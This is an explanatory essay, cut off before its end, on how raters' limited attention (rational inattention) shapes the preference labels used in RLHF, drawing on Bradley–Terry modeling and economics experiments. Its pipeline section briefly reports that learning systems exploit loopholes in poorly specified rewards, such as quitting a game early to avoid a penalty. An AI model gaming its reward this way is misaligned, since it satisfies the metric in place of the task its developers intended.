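# Rational inattention in human evaluation and what it means for training AI on human feedback

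## What do human comparisons contribute to training?

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of which of two outputs is better, mainly through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make these judgments, called raters, may be paid workers or volunteers, and they have limited time and attention for each one. Rational inattention, an economic theory of how people choose when attention takes effort, is therefore relevant to interpreting their judgments, especially near-even votes.

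### The training pipeline

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is difficult when success is hard to define formally, and that learning systems often find loopholes in a poor rule. Some learned to leave a game early to avoid a penalty. Developers could ask people to demonstrate the task instead, but that requires people who can do it well, and the resulting system struggles to outperform them. Two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and the name RLHF came later.

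Comparing answers is easier for people than demonstrating a good one. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the method, Lambert points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

Training a language model on human comparisons starts with a model that already writes fluent text and a collection of prompts, the questions or instructions that users might enter. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. This task is one comparison, and its recorded result is a label. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) represents the dataset as a list of records, each with a prompt, two outputs, and a label that is 1 if the first output was judged better and 0 if the second was.

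Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a single score. Training pushes its scores up for outputs that raters preferred and down for those they rejected. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that no person has read. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers add this step because asking people is expensive, and the reward model can take their place for most of the training.

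In the last stage, the language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning terms) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the simplest version, the calculation is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that each generated answer counts in proportion to its reward. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's outputs and train the reward model again. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this "online" form from an "offline" one, in which the developer works from a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected outputs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) notes that DPO keeps the same assumed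 link between choices and differences in reward.

Human judgment enters this part of training only through the labels. If the raters did not make a distinction, the reward model cannot learn it from their labels, and a policy trained against that reward model has no other source for it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label is a choice and a reward model produces numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

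P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the probability.

Running the formula backwards turns a vote into a score gap. This requires the log odds, which a coin illustrates well. If a bent coin lands heads 73% of the time, the odds of heads are 0.73 divided by 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A fair coin has odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of zero. A coin with the opposite bend, which lands heads 27% of the time, has log odds of about −1. The Bradley–Terry model sets the log odds of choosing A equal to the score gap:

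| Votes for A | Odds of A over B | Score gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 2.94 |

Equal steps in percentage correspond to different steps in score. Going from 55% to 73% adds about 0.8 to the score gap, while going from 73% to 95% adds almost 2.

The gaps also add up along a chain. If A beats B in 73% of votes and B beats C in 73%, the gap between A and C must be about 2, and A should beat C in 88% of votes. Real raters need not behave this way, and Lambert doubts that they do, because people's preferences shift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and have several dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. Developers still use the formula because it gives them the single score that reinforcement learning needs.

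Fitting a reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a single pair with many votes, the best fit reproduces the vote share. If 55 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is 0.20. If 50 choose A, the gap is zero, because zero is the only gap for which the formula gives 50%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives equal scores to two outputs that split the raters evenly, even if the outputs differ greatly in quality.

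Sampling error adds a little uncertainty. An even split among 100 votes is compatible with an underlying share of about 40% to 60%, and so with a gap of up to 0.4 in either direction. Collecting more votes narrows the range of possible gaps around zero.

In a dataset of the kind that Cai and Li describe, a pair may have only one label, so it can't show a split. But if a reward model is trained on many similar pairs whose labels favor each kind of output equally often, the best fit again gives the two kinds nearly equal scores.

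### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory has separate measures for how unpredictable a vote is and how much it reveals. Entropy measures unpredictability, usually in bits. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because most tosses come out as expected, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy.

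Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result. If the caller is always right, each call provides 1 bit of information about the coin. A caller who is right 73% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails, provides about 0.16 bits. A caller who never looks at the coin and calls "heads" or "tails" at random provides none.

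Every one of these callers says "heads" about half the time. Each call has an entropy of 1 bit, whether it carries full information about the coin or none. The listener can't work out which kind of caller is in the next room by tallying the calls, however long the tally runs. The listener would need other evidence, such as a look at some of the coins.

### How developers collect comparisons

Large AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators for this work and also buy labels from outside vendors, according to Cai and Li. Lambert says that a typical contract is worth about $500,000, that the data arrives in batches, and that the buyer discards much of the early data while both sides work out what they want. The two sides agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, were among the first a company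 published. They included pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless.

Interfaces also differ in the answers they allow. Some offer a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points and no tie, so every rater had to lean one way. Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A rater who saw no difference but had to pick a side therefore produces the same label as a rater who was certain.

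Companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two responses to one question and asks the user to click the better one. Cai and Li see an advantage in this, since people are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But nobody pays these users to be careful, and some may click at random. The usual checks on paid raters, such as planting questions with known answers, do not work when users write the prompts.

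The best-known public source of human comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe its main mode in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor enters a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled only A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the choice. Chen and colleagues studied a log of about 1.8 million of these "battles" from April 2023 to August 2024.

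By June 2026, the site had grown to more than 10 million monthly users and had gathered 82 million votes, according to Arena. The company mainly uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard, but some also reach training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares part of the feedback with model developers. Voting is voluntary, and the company, then called LMArena, told visitors that they didn't have to vote if they were unsure. The log may therefore leave out some of the comparisons that people found hardest.

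A visitor who presses the "both are bad" button judges the answers against their own standard, while a visitor who picks A or B only has to compare the two. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models that had not changed over the period and found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average, with its share rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People grew harder to please while their relative choices held steady, which is a good argument for training on comparisons rather than absolute ratings. The comparisons may still be inaccurate, since raters can consistently overlook the same flaw.

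### Time and agreement

A careful comparison can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave four raters pairs of long answers about a source document, such as a news article or a research paper. The questions were deliberately hard and required reasoning, synthesis or subjective judgment. Ranking A against B took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes, excluding outliers such as breaks. When raters also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each, the average rose only to 455 seconds. Raters evidently spent most of their effort reading the answers and deciding which they preferred.

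At 419 seconds per comparison, a rater completes eight or nine an hour, and 100,000 labels would take more than 11,000 hours. Short answers to easy questions surely go faster, but the figure gives an idea of how much work a developer is asking for when the outputs are long and the differences between them are subtle.

Even after all this reading, the raters often disagreed. On 100 items that every rater judged, CH-Wang and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for the choice between A and B. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If raters choose A and B about equally often overall, a kappa of 0.47 means that two raters give the same answer a little under three quarters of the time, compared with half the time by chance. CH-Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement and attribute it to the difficulty of the task,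 since one answer is rarely better than the other in every respect. Disagreement can have other causes too, and four raters on one demanding task provide only weak evidence of how often raters agree in general.

### Where human comparisons remain in use

Developers now get some of the reward from sources other than human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the comparing. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this statistically as replacing the probability that a human prefers A with the probability that an AI judge does. For mathematics and code, developers often need neither a human nor an AI judge, because a program can check the answer against a known solution or run a test. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using a rubric that breaks quality down into explicit criteria.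 An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one reward, which depends heavily on how good the judge is.

Companies still use human comparisons where there is no right answer to check, as with the tone of a reply or the clarity of an explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages crowd workers to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later training of its Gemini 3 Pro family. Google's customers can also tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, which Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other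 ways. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors, experienced professionals, and users' interactions with the company's products, but does not specifically mention comparisons.

It is harder to establish how much of the training signal still comes from people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Neither Google's summary nor Anthropic's passage on crowd workers gives a quantity. Human labels would still matter if their share were small, because AI judges have biases of their own and many developers keep some human supervision to anchor them. When developers use a few thousand human labels to check or correct a far larger number of AI labels, a defect in the human labels can affect many of the AI ones.

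Human comparisons may miss errors that take effort to find. Two answers to a medical question can read equally well even though one contains a wrong dose that takes ten minutes with a reference book to find. Raters who do not look it up will divide about evenly, as will raters who compare two equally good answers. Xing calls the first pair "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close". The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score gap of zero, so the gap does not show whether the answers are equally good or the raters missed an error.

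## What is rational inattention, and do people behave that way?

According to the theory of rational inattention, people decide what to look at, and how closely, by weighing the value of a better decision against the effort. For example, a rater might need ten minutes with a reference book to check the dose in a medical answer. Most answers give the right dose, and the rater may gain little by catching the rare mistake, so skipping the check may be sensible.

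Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021). The economist Christopher Sims gave this idea a mathematical form in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He treated a person as a communication channel, like a telephone line that carries only so many bits per second. However much information is available, a person's actions can reflect only what gets through the channel. Sims wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to economic news, but the same limit applies to someone reading two long answers.

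In rational inattention, any information is available to someone willing to process it, so people decide which questions to ask and how precise the answers should be. In doing so, they also decide which mistakes to risk. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that many earlier models instead gave a person noisy information of a fixed kind, such as an imprecise reading of a price.

Sims originally set a hard limit on how much information a person can process. Many later models instead subtract a penalty from the person's payoff for each unit of information processed, which allows people to give a decision more attention when more is at stake.

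### The rater's problem

Suppose a rater earns a payoff v_A for choosing output A and v_B for choosing output B. The payoff is whatever the rater gains from choosing well, such as a bonus, the satisfaction of doing the job properly or a better reply to their own question. It may be much smaller than the value of a correct label to the developer. The rater initially doesn't know the payoffs but has a prior belief about them from experience or a first glance.

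A rater decides what to find out, and then whether to pick A or B. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that both decisions can be described by the probability P_A(v) of picking A for each possible pair of payoffs v, with P_B(v) = 1 − P_A(v). This is because an optimal rater learns just enough to pick A or B. If the rater would pick A after either of two discoveries, the effort of telling them apart is wasted.

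The rater chooses these probabilities to maximize

expected payoff − κ × I(choice; payoffs).

Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the true payoffs, and κ is the cost of information, which converts I into the units of the payoff. Economists call this a Shannon cost, after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

Matějka and McKay motivate the mutual-information cost with a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions and pays the same price for each. The mutual information is proportional to the average number of questions the person needs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so κ is a price per nat.

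### Deriving the choice rule

Let p_A be the overall probability that the rater picks A, averaged over all the payoffs that the rater thinks possible. This is the rater's prior tendency towards A. The mutual information is then the average of

ln[P_A(v)/p_A] when the rater picks A, and ln[P_B(v)/p_B] when the rater picks B.

Each logarithm compares how likely a choice is under the true payoffs with how likely it is in general. A rater who never looks chooses with the same probabilities whatever the payoffs, so both logarithms are zero.

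Now suppose that the rater picks A slightly more often under one particular pair of payoffs. Each unit of added probability earns v_A and costs κ ln[P_A(v)/p_A] in extra information. (The change also shifts p_A a little, but the additional terms cancel.) The probability has to come from B, where the same reasoning applies. At the best strategy, the rater cannot gain by moving probability in either direction, so the net gains must be equal:

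v_A − κ ln[P_A(v)/p_A] = v_B − κ ln[P_B(v)/p_B].

Rearranging gives the log odds of choosing A:

ln[P_A(v)/P_B(v)] = (v_A − v_B)/κ + ln(p_A/p_B).

With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is p_i e^(v_i/κ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options, where p_i is the rater's prior tendency to choose option i. Economists call this kind of rule a logit. The prior tendencies are also part of the rater's strategy, so a complete solution must determine them too. It does this by requiring each one to equal the average of the choice probabilities it helps produce. If it is best never to pick an option, its prior tendency is zero and the rater ignores it.

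The first term in the log odds measures how strongly the rater responds to the true difference in payoffs. Doubling both payoffs has the same effect on it as halving κ. The second term is a default pull towards one output, which stays the same whatever the true payoffs are. Both terms depend on κ, the cost of information. As κ rises, the rater learns less about the two outputs and relies more on what seemed likely beforehand.

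If nothing distinguishes the outputs before the rater reads them, the default is zero and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap of (v_A − v_B)/κ. Matějka and McKay thus found a new way to derive this model. The usual derivation assumes that people evaluate each option with random noise of a particular statistical shape, for which Matějka and McKay could find no clear economic or psychological reason. In their derivation, the noise comes from people saving effort, so the score gap depends on how much effort looking takes as well as on the difference between the outputs. The attention-scaled model of labels in the next section starts from this result.

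### A fluent answer with a hidden error

Suppose a rater compares a fluent answer with a clumsy but correct one. The rater knows from experience that 10% of fluent answers of this kind contain a hidden error. The fluent answer is better unless it contains an error. The rater gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 for choosing the other.

A rater who always picks the fluent answer without looking for the error is right in 90% of cases. Even the most thorough search for the error can therefore add at most 0.1 to the expected payoff.

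In this symmetric problem, the choice rule implies that a rater who looks at all will be right with probability e^(1/κ)/(1 + e^(1/κ)), whichever answer they choose. At κ = 0.5 this is 88%, but the rater would be right 90% of the time by picking the fluent answer without looking. The rater therefore never looks and always picks the fluent answer, even when it is wrong.

At κ = 0.4 the figure is 92.4%, so some looking pays. To find out how much, let r be the share of all comparisons in which the rater rejects the fluent answer. It is flawed in 92.4% of the cases where the rater rejects it and in 7.6% of the cases where the rater accepts it. Together these must add up to the known error rate:

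0.924r + 0.076(1 − r) = 0.1.

This gives r = 0.028, so the rater rejects the fluent answer in about 2.8% of comparisons, although it is flawed in 10%. The rater correctly rejects a flawed answer in 2.6% of all comparisons, and so catches about 26% of the errors. The choice rule gives the same result, because the log odds of rejecting a flawed answer are 1/0.4 + ln(0.028/0.972), or about −1.03, which is a probability of about 26%.

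The information raises the rater's expected payoff by 0.024, but acquiring it uses up about 0.023 of that gain, so even this small amount of attention is barely worthwhile. If the payoff for a correct choice doubles to 2, or κ halves to 0.2, the rater catches about 94% of the errors. The table shows the solution for several values of κ, with a payoff of 1.

| Cost of information (κ) | Correct choices overall | Flawed answers rejected | Votes for the flawed answer |
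|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 92% | 26% | 74% |
| 0.35 | 95% | 48% | 52% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 99% | 94% | 6% |

Raters scrutinize answers less when flaws are rare. A rater starts looking only when the payoff divided by κ exceeds the logarithm of the odds that the fluent answer is sound. If 10% of answers contain errors, those odds are 9 to 1 and the rater looks if κ is below 0.455. If 1% do, the odds are 99 to 1 and κ must be below 0.218, so a rater with κ = 0.4 would catch no errors. A rater with κ = 0.5 never looks when 10% of fluent answers are flawed, but would catch 88% of the errors if half the answers were flawed. Maćkowiak and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why governments and businesses prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics and financial crises.

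A hidden flaw can also lead a clear majority of raters to choose the wrong answer. If many raters with κ = 0.4 judge the same flawed answer, 74% of them vote for it, and a reward model fitted to their votes scores it about 1 higher than the correct one. At κ = 0.35 the raters split almost evenly, and at κ = 0.2 nearly all of them catch the flaw. A developer who searches for hidden errors only among near-even votes would therefore miss the errors that raters overlook most often. Collecting more votes from similar raters would not help, because they have the same reasons not to look.

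### Testing the theory without knowing the costs

The example assumes that the rater knows the error rate and finds the exact best strategy. Whether people come close is hard to test, because an observer can see their choices but not their cost of attention. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, therefore looked for patterns of choice that would be irrational at any cost of attention.

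Caplin and Dean's method requires data on how often a person picks each option in each true state of the world. From this, an analyst can work out what the person knew, on average, when they picked an option. If a rater rejects 30 fluent answers and 24 of them contain errors, a rejected answer has an 80% chance of containing an error. The first condition, "no improving action switches", is that no other option would have been better on average given that knowledge. If wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one are equally bad, a rater violates this condition when most of the answers they reject are sound.

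The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares how a person attends to different tasks. In the paper's example, two states are equally likely. In one task, a person earns 10 for identifying the first state and 20 for identifying the second, and is right two thirds of the time. In another task, identifying either state earns 10, and the person is right three quarters of the time. The expected earnings are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If the person had paid the closer attention to the task with more at stake and swapped the other level to the second task, the total would have been about 17.9. The swap leaves the total cost of attention unchanged, so the person's behavior is not optimal under any set of attention costs.

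Caplin and Dean proved that any set of choices that meets both conditions fits some model of costly information. Their test is lenient because it lets the costs take almost any form. Nobody can run it on comparison labels alone, since the labels record what raters chose but not the true state.

### Dean and Neligh's experiments

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four laboratory experiments. In each one, students saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and picked an option whose value depended on the number of red balls. They knew in advance how likely each number was. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and choose correctly every time. A few students did, but the rest evidently found the effort too great for the reward. Each student repeated the same task at least 50 times with the balls in new positions, so Dean and Neligh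 could estimate how often the student chose each option for each number of red balls.

#### Do people adjust their attention?

The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Twenty-eight students chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a riskier one, worth 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and 30 or 40 if there were 49. Each point added to the chance of winning $20. Students had little to gain from finding out the number, so many took the safe option without doing so. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51.

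When there were 51 red balls, the third option was worthless, yet adding it raised the share of students' choices that went to the riskier option from 28.3% to 55.6%. The third option made it worthwhile to examine the screen, and students who did so sometimes discovered that the riskier option was best.

If people judged each option with a fixed amount of noise, adding an option could not have this effect, because a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. The usual justification for the Bradley–Terry model assumes fixed noise, so it cannot account for these students' choices. The amount of noise in a person's choices depends partly on what the person stands to gain by looking.

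#### How strongly do people respond to rewards?

The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. Fifty-two students again had to judge whether 49 or 51 balls were red, this time for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The behavior of 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions, so it is consistent with some cost of attention. In a task this simple, meeting the conditions mainly requires a student to be right more often than wrong and to become no less accurate as the reward rises.

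The students did not behave as Shannon costs predict, however. When both states are equally likely, the log odds of a correct answer should equal the reward divided by κ. An accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies a κ of about 7. With that κ, students should be almost perfectly accurate for 95 points. They reached 75%, which implies a κ of about 86.

Averaging over people can make a group look less responsive to rewards than its members are, so Dean and Neligh also analyzed students individually. They made 221 comparisons, each between two reward levels for the same student. Accuracy rose significantly less than Shannon costs predict in 66 of them and significantly more in 8.

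Students also differed widely from one another. Some were close to 100% accurate even for 5 points, while others stayed near 50% at every reward. A model with no attention at all best described 29% of the students.

The hidden-error example therefore probably overstates how much paying raters more would help. Doubling the payoff would be unlikely to raise the share of errors a rater catches from 26% to 94%.

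#### Do people miss rare states?

The third experiment is the closest to the hidden-error example because it made one state rare. Fifty-four students had to judge whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, and earned $10 if they were right. They misjudged the 53-ball state 29% of the time when the two states were equally likely, and 51% of the time when it had a 15% chance of appearing. The difference was just as visible, but students overlooked it more often because they did not expect it.

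Under Shannon costs, some students, like the rater with κ = 0.5, should have stopped looking once one state became likely enough. Dean and Neligh used each student's accuracy at even odds to predict who would stop. When one state had an 85% chance, 29% of the students expected to stop always picked the likelier option, compared with 13% of the others. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most of the students expected to stop still sometimes picked the less likely option. Real raters may also check occasionally when the theory predicts that they never will.

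Dean and Neligh (2023), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, also concludes that people adjust their attention to incentives but that Shannon costs do not describe how they do so. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, any model with noisy information implies random mistakes, and most models of costly information imply that people respond more to the truth when the stakes rise. Only the exact logit formula requires the Shannon cost. The formula's qualitative predictions are therefore more reliable than the percentages in the hidden-error example.

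### Do people judge the cost of attention correctly?

To use attention well, people must know roughly what they gain and give up by using it. Howard (2024) tested this on millions of online chess moves in *A Check for Rational Inattention*. A player who thinks longer about one move is likely to find a better one but has less time for later moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two, as the theory requires. Weaker players took too long on individual moves, and players short of time also departed from the theory.

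In *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a demanding task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention correctly. Practice and feedback did not always remove the error.

People thus respond to costs and benefits in the expected direction but can misjudge the amounts. This suggests that some raters, especially inexperienced ones, look less closely than they should even for their own benefit, or spend their time on the wrong comparisons. An analyst who infers the cost of information from a rater's choices may therefore be counting these misjudgments as well as actual effort.

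### Perceptual distance

Some differences are harder to see than others. For example, two black teas are harder to tell apart than water and coffee (Walker-Jones, 2019, *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*). Economists say that the two teas have less perceptual distance between them. Shannon costs do not account for perceptual distance.

To show why, Walker-Jones imagines a screen of 100 balls, with 40, 49, 51 or 60 of them red, each equally likely, and the rest blue. A person can accept or refuse a gamble that wins a sum if most of the balls are blue and loses the same sum if most are red. Under Shannon costs, people should accept the gamble as often with 49 red balls as with 40, though common sense suggests they will make fewer mistakes with 40.

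The reason is that Shannon's measure splits a person's uncertainty about the screen into uncertainty about which color has the majority and the remaining uncertainty about the exact number. Only the majority affects the payoff. Someone who behaves differently at 40 and at 49 has learned something about the exact number, and so has used attention on information that doesn't raise the payoff. An optimal person would learn only about the majority, with the same accuracy in both cases.

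Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment tested the prediction of equal accuracy on 23 students, who earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold. There were between 8 and 20 possible numbers, all close to 50, with the threshold in the middle. The prediction clearly failed. Students made more mistakes near the threshold, and their accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from 50.

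This gap in the theory matters when raters compare texts. Suppose a medical answer could either state a tenfold overdose in its first line or imply it through a faulty unit conversion nine paragraphs later. If the two errors are equally harmful and equally likely, the Shannon model predicts that raters will catch both equally often. The model alone therefore cannot explain why some comparisons are harder because the error is hidden.

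The simplest fix is to let κ vary, with a high value for comparisons whose differences are hard to find and a low value for easy ones. This keeps the choice rule and works reasonably well when some comparisons are harder than others, such as one between two long legal memos and one between two limericks. It works less well when difficulty varies within a single comparison. If a rater does not yet know whether the overdose is in the first line or the ninth paragraph, κ would have to be low for the first possibility and high for the second, but each comparison has only one κ.

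Other researchers have changed the cost function instead. Hébert and Woodford, for example, proposed grouping similar states, such as 40 and 41 red balls, into "neighborhoods" and adding a cost for telling apart states within the same neighborhood. Dean and Neligh fitted several models to the combined data from their second and fourth experiments and scored them on a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The Shannon model scored 1,689. Adding neighborhoods alone did not improve the fit, but combining them with a more flexible response to incentives lowered the score to 647. In the fourth experiment, models with neighborhoods best described 73% of the students.

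Walker-Jones proposes a cost function in which some questions about the world take more effort to answer than others. Such differences can mislead anyone who infers values from choices. Suppose an investor compares a local business with a foreign one, and the two are equally likely to be good or bad, but the local one is easier to investigate. The investor knows more about the local business, and so is more likely to choose it when both are good and to avoid it when both are bad. An analyst who fits a logit model to these choices will conclude that a good local business is better than it is and that a bad one is worse. The analyst cannot detect this error by checking how often the investor chooses each business overall.

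Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates the cost of learning what an option contains from the cost of learning which circumstances apply. A person choosing health insurance may not understand what each plan covers, or may not know which illnesses to expect. Clearer descriptions of the plans help only with the first problem. Raters similarly have to work out both what an answer claims and whether the claim is true. A better layout could make the answer easier to follow without making the claim easier to check.

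### The same choices can have different explanations

Fosgerau and co-authors showed that the shape of people's choice probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems about which of the several available cost functions is right. They compared rational inattention with additive random utility models, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random shock and the person picks the option with the highest total. Shocks with one distribution lead to the logit model, and shocks with a bell-shaped distribution lead to the probit, another common model.

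In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) replaced Shannon's entropy with a broader family of measures that, unlike Shannon's, allow what a person learns about one option to carry over to similar ones. They found that for every additive random utility model, there is a cost of information that leads a rationally inattentive person to choose with the same probabilities. The reverse also holds for costs within their family. Therefore, if one kind of model fits a set of vote shares perfectly, the other kind can too.

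The interpretation of a near-even vote still depends on the model. In a random utility model, raters have all the relevant information but their evaluations fluctuate, so a near-even vote suggests that the two outputs have about the same average value. Under rational inattention, the vote does not justify that conclusion.

The equivalence holds only for one given prior over states, as the published version states (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020). The matching random utility model includes the rater's prior expectations as a constant in each option's value. If those expectations change, a rationally inattentive rater attends to different information and the constant changes too, whereas the values in an ordinary random utility model should stay the same.

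In the hidden-error example with κ = 0.5, the rater catches no errors when 10% of answers are flawed. If that share rises to 50%, the rater catches 88% of errors after learning of the change. A rater with fixed values and random noise would catch the same share of errors in both cases.

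## How much does a label reveal when the rater's attention is limited?

Under rational inattention, a rater's log odds combine a response to the true difference in payoffs with a default pull towards one option. Xing uses the same structure as a model of comparison labels. If q is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B, then

ln[q/(1 − q)] = η + βΔ.

The reward gap Δ is A's deliberative reward minus B's. Deliberative reward (R*) is the value a rater would give an output after processing all the relevant information under the criterion the developer intended. The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the gap moves the rater's log odds. It is never negative, and when it is zero, the rater's choice does not depend on the gap. The default η covers everything that favors one output regardless of the gap, such as its position on the screen, its format, or a belief that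 answers of this kind are usually sound.

This is the Bradley–Terry model when β = 1 and η = 0. If every comparison has the same positive β and no default, fitting a Bradley–Terry model still gives the right ranking, because each score is β times the deliberative reward.

Reward has no natural unit. If a developer doubles all the numbers on the reward scale, β must halve to describe the same rater. A β of 0.1 is therefore low only relative to the β values of other comparisons on the same scale.

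### How far does rational inattention support the formula?

In the Shannon choice rule, β is 1/κ and η is ln(p_A/p_B), where κ is the cost of information and p_A and p_B are the rater's prior tendencies to choose A and B. Xing's formula then holds exactly if the rater's payoffs follow the developer's criterion and the rater's best strategy is interior, meaning the rater sometimes picks each output.

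Even then, the formula holds only conditional on the realized evidence, meaning what is actually true of the pair. If a fluent medical answer contains a wrong dose, the formula gives the share of raters who pick that answer given the error, even though they do not know about it when they start. In the earlier example of a hidden error with κ = 0.4, β is 2.5 and the default towards the fluent answer is 3.53. The gap is −1 when the fluent answer is flawed, so the log odds of choosing it are 3.53 − 2.5 = 1.03, and 74% of raters choose the flawed answer.

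The formula does not give the share of votes averaged over sound and flawed answers. In the example, 90% of fluent answers are better by 1 and 10% are worse by 1, so the average gap is 0.8. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives the fluent answer 99.6% of votes, but the true average is 97.2%.

It also fails at the boundaries. A rater with κ = 0.5 always picks the fluent answer without looking, so the error has no effect on the choice even though 1/κ is 2. At the opposite extreme, a rater who already knows which output is better picks it every time, so the log odds of that choice are infinite.

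For these reasons, Xing treats the formula as a "reduced form", a compact description of how labels depend on the gap. Rational inattention motivates the formula but does not prove it in general. Under this reading, η can include effects of order and format that no rater chose, and β can include skill and eyesight as well as attention.

A rater's other work can also affect κ, which measures what the rater gives up to get one more unit of information. Matějka and McKay point out that κ need not be the same for every unit. If each unit takes more effort than the one before, κ is the effort the last unit takes. If the rater instead has a fixed capacity, κ is the value that capacity would have had in other work. A rater with a long queue of tasks may therefore have a lower β than the same rater on a quiet day.

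If a rater gains only a tenth of what the developer gains from a correct label, β is a tenth as large, even though the text is no harder to check.

The linear relationship between log odds and reward depends on the Shannon cost. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025, *Modeling information acquisition*) derive choice rules for a much wider class of costs, with another function in place of the logit's exponential. Some of these costs describe people who, like the students Dean and Neligh studied, respond less to higher stakes than the Shannon model predicts. For such people, β would shrink as the reward gap grew.

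Xing also examined an existing dataset in which the experimenters had set the gap. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their pooled choices followed a logistic curve with β = 1.14 per step of difficulty. Individual values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold range in how strongly people responded to the same visible difference. The estimates cannot separate attention from eyesight, and judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers.

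### Two pairs with the same vote

If two responses are hard to compare because they are close in quality, Δ is small in the formula. If they differ a lot in quality but the difference is hard to notice, Δ is large and β is small.

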